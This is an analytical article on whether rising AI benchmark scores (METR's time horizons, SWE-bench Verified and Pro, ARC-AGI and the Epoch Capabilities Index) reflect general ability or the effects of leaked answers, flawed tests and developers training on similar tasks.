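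An error of this size hardly matters over the whole chart. The horizon doubled more than 11 times between GPT-2 (2 seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), so two-thirds of a doubling at the end would change the long-run slope by a few percent. The error matters much more over a shorter window. With a seven-month doubling time, gains in general ability add about 1.7 doublings in a year. If practice adds another 0.67 that year, the total is 2.4 and the doubling time appears to be five months.

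That is close to the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues estimated from 2024 models. But two tasks can't explain their estimate. The best 2024 model had a horizon of about 39 minutes, and METR had more tasks of about that length, so the same speed-up would have required more than two extra successes.

As models began to solve most of the suite, the choice of statistical method also mattered more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularization, a term in the fit that discourages extreme values. Fixing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

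### The replies about the curve

Goel also suspected that METR's formula produced the exponential. He estimated each model's horizon from its overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, using the same slope for every model, and got the same trend without knowing which tasks any model had solved. He thought the horizons might add little information beyond accuracy scores.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, responded by refitting the same results with a straight line, so that success falls linearly with the logarithm of task length. Some of the fits were very bad and the error bars were huge, but the time horizons still grew exponentially. The researcher explained that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and that models' raw scores on them have been rising at a roughly steady rate. Together, these make the horizons grow exponentially whichever curve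 is fitted.

Others in the discussion also checked this. One estimated the success rate around each task length separately and kept every length at which a 50% rate was statistically possible. This gave wider ranges but a similar overall trend. Another dropped the tasks of under a minute and found almost the same relation between length and average success, with a slope of −0.076 per doubling against −0.072 in the paper. Length then explained only 51% of the variation in success, down from 83%, though someone replied that any narrower range of lengths would lower that share. Goel wrote that he was starting to think the logistic fit didn't matter.

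Nguyen and Fithian later tested the fit more thoroughly on METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks. They allowed the relation between task length and difficulty to curve, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Their curves predicted unseen results better than METR's fit, mostly for the GPT-4 generation of models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two fits are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

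All of these methods start from the same record of which tasks each model solved. A commenter on Goel's post gave the raw scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, which has about twice GPT-5's horizon. At that level, about five points of raw score correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If practice on security contests raised a model's score by one point and improved nothing else, its estimated horizon would rise by roughly a fifth of a doubling, or 15%, under any of the curves. If each new model made a similar gain, the trend would be steeper but would still look like a clean exponential.

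The METR researcher's reply addresses the charge that the formula created the trend, but not Goel's other argument, that scores rose partly because developers were training on the same subjects. Goel made this point in his answer, calling the match between METR's topics and the laboratories' priorities "the more risky confounder". Nguyen and Fithian put representative tasks first on their checklist for a meaningful time horizon, then assume that METR's tasks meet that requirement.

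### Private tasks and public solutions

METR withholds most HCAST tasks so that nobody trains a model on them, accidentally or deliberately. Nathan Witkin argues that this protection is incomplete. In *Against the METR graph*, which the AI publication Transformer ran in an edited version, he notes that by METR's own account about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families behind the chart to METR's published ratings of contamination risk. Of those 35, 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions and another 10 of tasks that were public without their solutions. He concludes that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks on the chart carry some contamination risk, but he counted families, which contain different numbers of tasks, and could not match the remaining 11 families.

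*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* tests how much leaked solutions might have contributed to the trend. Its writer redid the extrapolation using only the tasks that METR had marked as fully private. The first version moved the projected date of what the writer jokingly called the Singularity back to mid-2039. After corrections, the date was mid-2030, or mid-2029 using only models from GPT-4o onwards. The writer remained unsure how much the result reflected anything real, because so few tasks were left. If leaked solutions had caused most of the trend, though, the corrected result should have looked more like the first one.

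The contributor also doubted that METR could be certain a task was "fully private". The contributor's own task had that label, but METR could not have known whether the contributor had reused its ideas elsewhere or shared a solution.

Even perfect secrecy would not guard against environment-targeted training, since a model can practise on similar security contests without ever seeing METR's.

### What METR and the developers have said about training

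Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, published a note for METR on the paper's limits in January 2026, a month after Goel's post. Kwa's remark that anything a program can grade can become a training environment applies to every task on the chart, including the private ones.

METR also has a much smaller budget than the developers. Kwa writes that METR did "the least work we could" to get a reliable result, because building tasks and timing people on them was so expensive. Developers can buy far more tasks for training than the 170 in METR's original set.

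METR's choice of tasks also brings them close to training environments. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. Environment builders aim for about the same difficulty. He concedes that this could introduce selection bias, although METR tries to design tasks that are equally fair to people and models.

Kwa agreed with Goel about the shortage of long tasks. He wrote that the original number was fine, but that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem for measuring newer models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

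Kwa also passed on his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that most of the longer tasks have only estimates of how long they take humans, not measured times, so a consistent error in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Kwa still stood by the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, and the extrapolation that reaches a one-month horizon in 2030.

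In their paper, Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth may have been faster since 2024 because developers had begun using RL to make models better at long, multi-step work. This could continue to speed up the trend, or it could be a one-time gain from the easiest improvements, after which growth would slow. Overall, they thought RL was more likely to make growth faster than it was from 2019 to 2024. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) includes automatic scoring, which suits RL, among its cautions about METR's results.

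Developers have said much less about the chart's tasks. Barak said OpenAI is interested in long tasks because it wants models that can help with AI research, and METR chose its tasks because they indicate that ability. The Codex work that Goel mentioned fits the same motive, but he cites no developer that admits to training on HCAST tasks or close copies of them. The case for a boost therefore rests on the shared subjects and the ease of commissioning similar tasks, and nobody outside the developers can check it directly.

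### Witkin's case against the tasks themselves

Witkin would object to the chart even if no model had been trained on similar tasks. He starts from five differences that Kwa and colleagues list between their tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended it can be. The agent never has to deal with other agents and rarely has to manage limited resources. A single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the agent's surroundings rarely change unless it acts on them.

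METR had tried to measure the effect of such differences by rating the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Witkin points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and he thinks there is a strong case for making that the headline result. But in the same analysis, METR found that although messier tasks were harder for models of every generation, scores on them rose about as fast as on the cleaner half and showed no sign of levelling off.

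If that holds, the chart's horizons are too long for messy work, but its slope is about right. However, both halves consist of tasks that a program can grade, so developers could have built practice environments for either, and the comparison would not show a boost shared by both.

A smaller METR experiment did use work without automatic grading. METR gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 a handful of real issues from one of its own software projects, and the project's maintainers graded the answers as they would a colleague's code. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors on these issues. The models did about as well as the chart predicts from the contractors' times, but worse than it predicts from the maintainers' times. The issue that maintainers found simplest was adding short comments to ten files, which took them less than five minutes. The models did not succeed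 at it in about 30 attempts.

This supports the chart as a measure of what a newcomer to a project could do. But the evidence covers only a few issues and no model later than o1, so it can't show whether the heavier training of 2025 opened a gap.

Witkin's other main complaint is about the measurements of how long humans take to complete the tasks. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he estimates about three successful timings per task. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although they could earn bonuses for speed. These are fair reasons to doubt the number of hours reported for any one model, but they cast less doubt on the slope. The task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, and Kwa reports that random errors in the timings made little difference to the trend.

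In the comments under the Transformer article, a reader cited other benchmarks in support of METR's result. Someone replied that those benchmarks could not confirm it because developers were "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". Kwa and colleagues had tried such a check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes. The time horizon there also grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks.

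METR attributes at least part of the steeper trend on SWE-bench Verified to the time labels. Labellers tended to underestimate how long the benchmark's easiest tasks take, which makes weak models' horizons too short and the line too steep. Training on bug-fix environments would also steepen the line. But the data run only from late 2023 through 2024, before most of the large collections of similar tasks appeared, so the labels are the more likely cause for those years.

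## SWE-bench and ARC-AGI: two benchmarks replaced as scores rose

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes, was the standard test of coding agents when Kwa and colleagues checked METR's trend against it. OpenAI, which had published it, abandoned it in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor called SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation in July. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, is on its third version.

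Each replacement is a rough natural experiment. If models with high scores on the old tasks do much worse on new ones that require similar skills, part of the earlier rise may have been specific to the old tasks. But people usually design a new benchmark to be harder because the old one has become too easy, so the size of the drop proves little without something to compare it with.

### Scores on Verified and Pro

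SWE-bench asks a model to fix a reported bug without seeing the tests that will grade the fix. The original set has 2,294 tasks. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 from Django, a toolkit for building websites, so knowing Django well is a large advantage. OpenAI made the Verified set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks that require longer changes, drawn from public, held-out and commercial repositories, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026). OpenAI quotes scores on the 731 public tasks.

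| Period | Best score on Verified | Best score on Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 40–52% | not yet published |
| Second half of 2025 | 74.9% | 23.3% |
| February to April 2026 | 80.9% | 57.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 97.0% | 80.3% |

These scores come from several testers. OpenAI reported the middle two Verified scores, and the first and last Pro scores appear in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The 57.7% is OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4, which Quesma (2026) listed among mostly self-reported scores in April. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes reproducing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 numbers in a separate set-up. The 97.0% is Claude Opus 5's score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which tests nearly every model with the same minimal software. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 69.0% there, so the rise on one set-up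 was 28 points over about a year. Changes of set-up can also look like progress, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its own agent software in February 2026.

Percentage scores have less room to rise near 100%, so odds (successes per failure) are a fairer way to compare rates of progress. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best odds on Verified rose from 3.0 to 4.2, a factor of 1.4 in six months. On Pro they rose from 0.30 to 4.1, a factor of 13 in eight months. Forecasters would have concluded that coding progress had almost stalled if they followed only Verified, or that it was extremely fast if they followed only Pro.

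### Broken tests and leaked answers

Bad tests explain much of the apparent stall. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check for fixes to three bugs, though the task description covers only one.

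If nobody could solve those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The auditors may have been too pessimistic, newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or the models may have seen the answers.

OpenAI has some evidence that models had seen SWE-bench tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests required a parameter not mentioned in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later Django release had added it. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose in the six months before OpenAI gave up on the benchmark, although earlier models may have solved some of them. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three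 models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found more extensive leakage. Its researchers gave models a task's ID and a few fragments of the bug report, but no access to the code. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of Verified tasks, and recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%. A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task without it, so neither percentage measures how much the scores are inflated.

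A model can pick up these answers from ordinary training on public code, without any training environment. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of this on SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix. But an automated review judged 200 of Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and engineers put the number at 249. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so even on the lower count it has passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes are easier to get because 4% to 9% of Pro's tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

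But SWE-bench Pro's flaws were there from the start, so although they distort the level of the score, they could explain the 57-point rise only if models had learned to get around them. Leaks are also rarer, so the main possible explanations are better general ability and practice on imitations of the benchmark, such as the SWEAP Pro set in Scale AI's catalogue.

Quesma's list gives a small hint of such practice. In April, MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model, had a Pro score of 56.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 53.4%. On a set of new bug fixes from February, Opus 4.6 beat MiniMax M2.7 by 13 points. However, the developers reported the Pro scores themselves, and differences in the software around the models could also explain the reversal.

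### New bug fixes every month

That February set is part of the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard. In *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, Andriushchenko (2026) describes how the team, at the cloud company Nebius, collects bug reports and fixes that appeared after models' training data ended. SWE-bench-Live (2025) is built similarly, and by June 2025 it had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories.

Scores on a leaderboard like SWE-rebench do not form a usable trend line, because both the tasks and the rules change. In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 new tasks, according to the news site AI-Radar. In February it solved 65.3% of 57. Between those two batches, SWE-rebench removed its limit of 80 steps per attempt and began supplying the names of functions that the tests call. The next batch, from March to May, had 110 tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. The technology site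 WinCentral reports that GPT-5.5 scored between 58.9% and 62.7%, depending on how long it reasoned.

Comparing models on one month's tasks is safer. Six pairs of older and newer versions of the same model appear in both SWE-rebench's February results and Vals AI's table.

| Older and newer version | Verified (%) | Fresh February tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | 70.0, 77.4 | 60.0, 60.7 |
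| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 75.8, 78.2 | 64.4, 62.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.4, 78.0 | 56.8, 58.2 |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5.1 | 69.4, 76.4 | 58.7, 62.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.5 | 60.2, 70.0 | 57.4, 58.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5, M2.7 | 74.2, 73.8 | 54.6, 51.9 |

The newer version gained an average of 5.3 points on Verified and 0.5 on the fresh tasks. Several of the newer models came out after the February tasks, so any leak would have raised their scores on the fresh tasks and narrowed the difference between the two gains.

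Greater difficulty alone does not explain how scores changed between Verified and the fresh tasks. If difficulty were the only difference, every model's odds of success should fall by roughly the same factor. Claude Opus 4.6's odds roughly halved, from 3.6 to 1.9, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell by almost two-thirds, from 3.0 to 1.1. But the odds for gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open-weight model from OpenAI, hardly changed, as it scored 33.6% on Verified and 33.3% on the fresh tasks. Memorization of Verified's answers could produce this pattern, as could training aimed at its particular projects.

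This evidence is suggestive at best. Each of the 57 tasks is worth 1.8 points, and the two testers used different agent software and sometimes different reasoning settings. No model solved more than about 75% of the February tasks even with five attempts at each, so some of the tasks may be unfair, which would narrow the score gaps between good models.

Fresh tasks do not remove the boost from practice on the bug-fix format. *SWE-rebench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, describes one pipeline that produced more than 21,000 tasks suited to RL and also supplies the fresh test. If scores on the fresh test rise more slowly than scores on Verified, the difference is some evidence about the effects of leaked answers and of Verified's 12 projects, but almost none about the effect of that practice.

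### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

All these benchmarks use tests to judge whether a fix is good. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR instead asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four active maintainers from three of Verified's 12 projects reviewed 296 fixes for 95 tasks, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

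METR counted any fix that failed the tests as rejected. It also sent the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect taste or chance. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

After the correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate still averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem.

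The evidence on the trend is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. METR treats the trend result as only suggestive, so the study supports correcting the level of Verified scores but leaves open whether the trend needs correcting.

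METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer would revise the fix after a review. The study also doesn't show that RL caused the gap, although rewarding models for passing tests would tend to produce a gap because it gives no credit for readable code. Models can improve on qualities that tests ignore. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

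A newer result suggests that the gap has persisted. Snorkel AI (2026), which sells training data and runs a benchmark of senior engineers' work, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the benchmark's tasks when judged by tests alone and 34.7% when code quality also counted. The second score is 56% of the first, while in METR's uncorrected figures acceptance was a third to a half of the test score. The two studies judged quality differently, so this is weak evidence that the gap has narrowed.

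### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the left grid into the right one, then apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles are supposed to share a rule, so memorising answers should not help.

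ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs ARC-AGI, publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others hidden. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, because their developers could in principle record the questions sent to their servers. It reserves a fully private set for contest entries that run without internet access. Like METR's private tasks, the hidden sets guard against leaked answers but not against practice on similar puzzles.

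| Version | Appeared | Score near the start | Later best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3 preview, December 2024), 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026), 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first big jump was to 75.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) states that OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because the public puzzles are meant for training. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without this training, so its effect on the score was unknown.

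OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and told ARC Prize that the released model had not trained on ARC data. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort, 23 points below the preview, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. But the released model also used less computing power, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat, so the 23-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of training on ARC data.

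ARC Prize later found signs of ARC data in another company's model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, it reported that the model had used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours. ARC Prize concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. Chollet and his colleagues no longer considered hidden puzzles sufficient protection when the public and hidden ones look so alike.

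ARC-AGI-3 switches to small interactive games, which the model plays without instructions, so it has to discover both the controls and the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the cleanest comparison because ARC Prize tested it on all three versions within about a month. It scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, 77% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The model's general ability was the same throughout, so the differences come from the tasks and the scoring.

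People solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, so the fall to 0.4% is strong evidence that a high score on the grid puzzles did not predict success on unfamiliar tasks that people can manage. It is weaker evidence of overfitting, because the games also require planning and memory over many moves. The scoring also exaggerates the fall, because a model loses credit for every extra move. A model that needs ten times as many moves as a person gets about 1% for the level.

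The recovery took less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, the figure ARC Prize treats as comparable across developers. On the same day, the same model with unchanged weights scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long history of moves.

### Telling targeting from general ability

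Scores would recover quickly if developers had built thousands of similar games, which are easy to generate and score. They would also recover quickly if general ability had improved, because the first low score came from a test on which a model fails nearly everything until it can handle all the steps of a game. The 0.5% and 62.7% scores therefore don't favour either explanation.

Running older models on the new tasks would help separate targeting from general ability. Developers cannot easily aim at a benchmark before it is published, so the scores of earlier models show how fast the relevant skill was growing without targeting. If the odds of success rise at a steady rate from the older models through the newer ones, general ability is the simpler explanation. A sudden steepening soon after publication points to targeting, particularly if other benchmarks do not steepen at the same time.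 This method works for SWE-bench Pro, where 2025 models already scored well above zero, but it works badly for ARC-AGI-3, where they all scored close to zero and there is no earlier slope to measure.

The other useful comparison is with a matched set of tasks in a different format. For bug fixing, the same kinds of faults could be presented in a conversation with a colleague, with maintainers judging the result. For ARC-AGI-3, the matched set could be games that people find equally easy but that have different controls and show the screen differently. Testers would need to run the same models on the benchmark, on fresh tasks in its own format and on the matched set.

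| Why the benchmark score rose | Fresh tasks, same format | Matched tasks, different format |
|---|---|---|
| The model had seen the answers | little or no rise | little or no rise |
| The model had practised on imitations | similar rise | smaller rise |
| General ability improved | similar rise | similar rise |

For SWE-bench Verified, the results on fresh tasks fit the top row best, at least for the models of late 2025 and early 2026. SWE-bench Pro allows a partial version of the same test, because its held-out and commercial repositories are much harder to leak than its public ones. A model that does equally well on both groups of repositories has probably not memorised answers, but it may still have trained on tasks in the same format.

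*SWE-at-Scale* describes a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, with 113 tasks that people wrote for it and solutions that were never added to the public projects. This avoids the leaked answers that spoiled Verified. Careful task writers can also avoid mismatched tests, but vendors could still sell imitations of the benchmark.

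## The Epoch Capabilities Index and other composite scores

A developer can cheaply buy imitations of one benchmark, but imitating dozens takes much more work. A composite index should therefore be harder to distort than a single benchmark such as SWE-bench or ARC-AGI. How much harder depends on which benchmarks the index includes and how it weights them.

### From 59 benchmarks to one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index combined 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI first analysed what it captures. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with index scores for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including SWE-bench Verified. It takes scores for another 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and for the remaining 14, mostly older tests, from developers' own reports.

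The 32 benchmarks include ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons, so METR's chart and Epoch's index are not fully independent. Scale AI's catalogue offers training sets named after Terminal-Bench and the Remote Labor Index.

Epoch first puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice tests, 0 is the score expected from random guessing. Where Epoch knows how many questions are faulty, it sets 1 to the highest score a model could get despite the errors. For example, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had errors. A perfect model could have scored only 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.70. When a model has several results on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch keeps the highest.

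It then fits one equation to all the scores, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. C is the model's capability, which becomes its index score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty in Epoch's fit, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

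METR's version replaces C with the logarithm of the time horizon and D with the logarithm of the task length. METR gets the task length by timing people, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores. Epoch's fit estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power.

Epoch fits the equation only to existing scores, without filling in missing results. If the same ten models average 80% on one test and 20% on another, the second must be harder. The fit accounts for this difference, so a model that took only harder tests can still be placed on the common scale. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about a model's capability.

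The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch notes that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Ten benchmarks, one targeted or nine

Suppose an index has ten benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.14. Results from many other models have already fixed these values. A new model with a capability of 150 scores 50% on all ten.

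Suppose a model with a capability of 150 scores 50% on each of ten benchmarks. Its developer then trains it on imitations of one benchmark, and its score there rises to 80%, the score expected of a model with a capability of 160. The other nine scores stay at 50%. If the benchmarks have equal slopes and equally noisy results, the fitted capability is close to the average of the capabilities that the ten scores imply, so the index rises to about 151. If the developer instead trains the model on task families that nine of the ten benchmarks share, and all nine scores rise to 80%, the index rises to about 159.

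| Benchmarks that the training raised | Index score | Progress this would seem to represent, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 150 | none |
| 1 of 10 | about 151 | about four weeks |
| 5 of 10 | about 155 | about four months |
| 9 of 10 | about 159 | nearly eight months |

Unequal slopes weaken the protection. If results are equally noisy, a benchmark's weight in the fit grows with the square of its slope, so ARC-AGI counts almost seven times as much as WeirdML. In an index with nine benchmarks as shallow as WeirdML and one as steep as ARC-AGI, the steep one would carry 43% of the weight, so the ten-point boost on it alone would raise the index by more than 4 points. Missing results have a similar effect. If a model has only four scores and its developer targeted one of those benchmarks, the index rises by 2.5 points instead of 1.

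The fit's one defence against this is to estimate how noisy each benchmark is and give less weight to any benchmark where models' scores often depart from what the rest of the index predicts. But when most of the benchmarks share a boost, the nine targeted benchmarks agree with each other, so the one that developers have left alone looks noisy and loses weight.

In general, a model's index score is its general ability plus a weighted average of its boosts on each benchmark. Averaging over more benchmarks smooths out differences between the boosts, but they don't cancel because they are nearly always positive. The index tracks the trend in general ability only if the weighted average boost stays about the same from one generation of models to the next. That average can rise when each new model has practiced on a larger share of the benchmarks, even if no two developers target the same one.

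### The speed-up of 2024

The paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), proposed using such an index to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, including one that might come from AI automating AI research. A growing boost to scores from training on benchmark-like environments would also look like an acceleration, so the strength of the evidence for the recent acceleration matters.

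Epoch AI examined 17 models that each set a new record between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried thousands of possible break dates, and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, which Epoch summarises as a 90% acceleration. When Epoch resampled the data, the ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

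A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, treats models that reason at length before answering as a separate series, beginning with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The highest score among these models has risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among other models.

| Record model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
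| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

No model released in the following two months beat Claude Fable 5. By late August the fitted line had reached 165, though 162.5 was still inside its 90% range. The best score on Epoch's model pages has since risen to 173.

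Even the late end of the estimated range for the break comes before the first reasoning models. A one-time jump could explain this, because two lines that have to meet cannot show a jump, so a sudden rise in late 2024 would pull the estimated break earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later models, and a pair of separate lines that allows a jump did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The difference between the jump and the faster improvement matters for forecasting because only the faster improvement continues.

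At Epoch's rough rate of 5 points per doubling, a gain of 8.3 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every seven months, and a gain of 14 to 15.5 points a year means it doubles about every four months. These are close to METR's own figures for the whole period and for recent models, respectively. The agreement is less convincing because both measures rely heavily on the same kinds of task.

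### Two readings of the speed-up

On the more favourable reading, RL on automatically checkable tasks made models much better at reasoning through problems, and the index reflects that improvement. Epoch points to more RL, more computing power per answer, and models that write out their reasoning, all of which arrived within a few months of each other. Any of these changes could improve ability on tasks that nobody had targeted. The index also covers areas well beyond code and mathematics, including chess puzzles, fiction writing and geography.

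Alternatively, the index may lean towards the tasks that developers train on. Epoch requires each component to have a score between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings based on people's preferences, such as WebDev Arena. This rule favours tests with a clear right answer, though it still allows some that human experts grade.

The best evidence for this reading comes from a 2026 report in which Epoch looked for a speed-up in four measures. Epoch found that progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and a separate mathematics index, but not on WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on this kind of work. Epoch also warns that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training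 and programs can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

However, WeirdML alone is weak evidence. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. WeirdML's slope is also shallow, so a given gain in capability changes its score less than it would change a steep benchmark's, and noise can more easily hide a change of pace.

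If general ability kept its earlier pace, attributing all growth above that pace to a boost gives an upper limit on the boost's effect. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024. At 8.3 points a year, the record would have reached about 146 by June 2026, roughly the level of the best models in spring 2025. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. If the entire 17-point difference were boost, it would equal more than three doublings of the time horizon, and the frontier would be more than a year behind where the index puts it. If half of it were boost, the frontier would be about seven months behind. We can't determine from Epoch's analyses or WeirdML how much of the difference is boost.

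### What the common factor contains

Epoch AI found two dimensions in the scores, a large general one and a much weaker one that sets Claude models apart, and the weights of individual benchmarks help to interpret them. In the first dimension, the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights all have positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30. No single subject dominates, as these benchmarks range from science questions to competition mathematics, programming and video games.

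The second dimension gives positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-ranked models on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

A developer's emphasis can therefore show up in benchmark scores, at least faintly, when other developers have different priorities. If all of them trained on the same families, the effect would appear in the first dimension and look like general capability. Vendors make this more likely by selling the same environments to competing laboratories.

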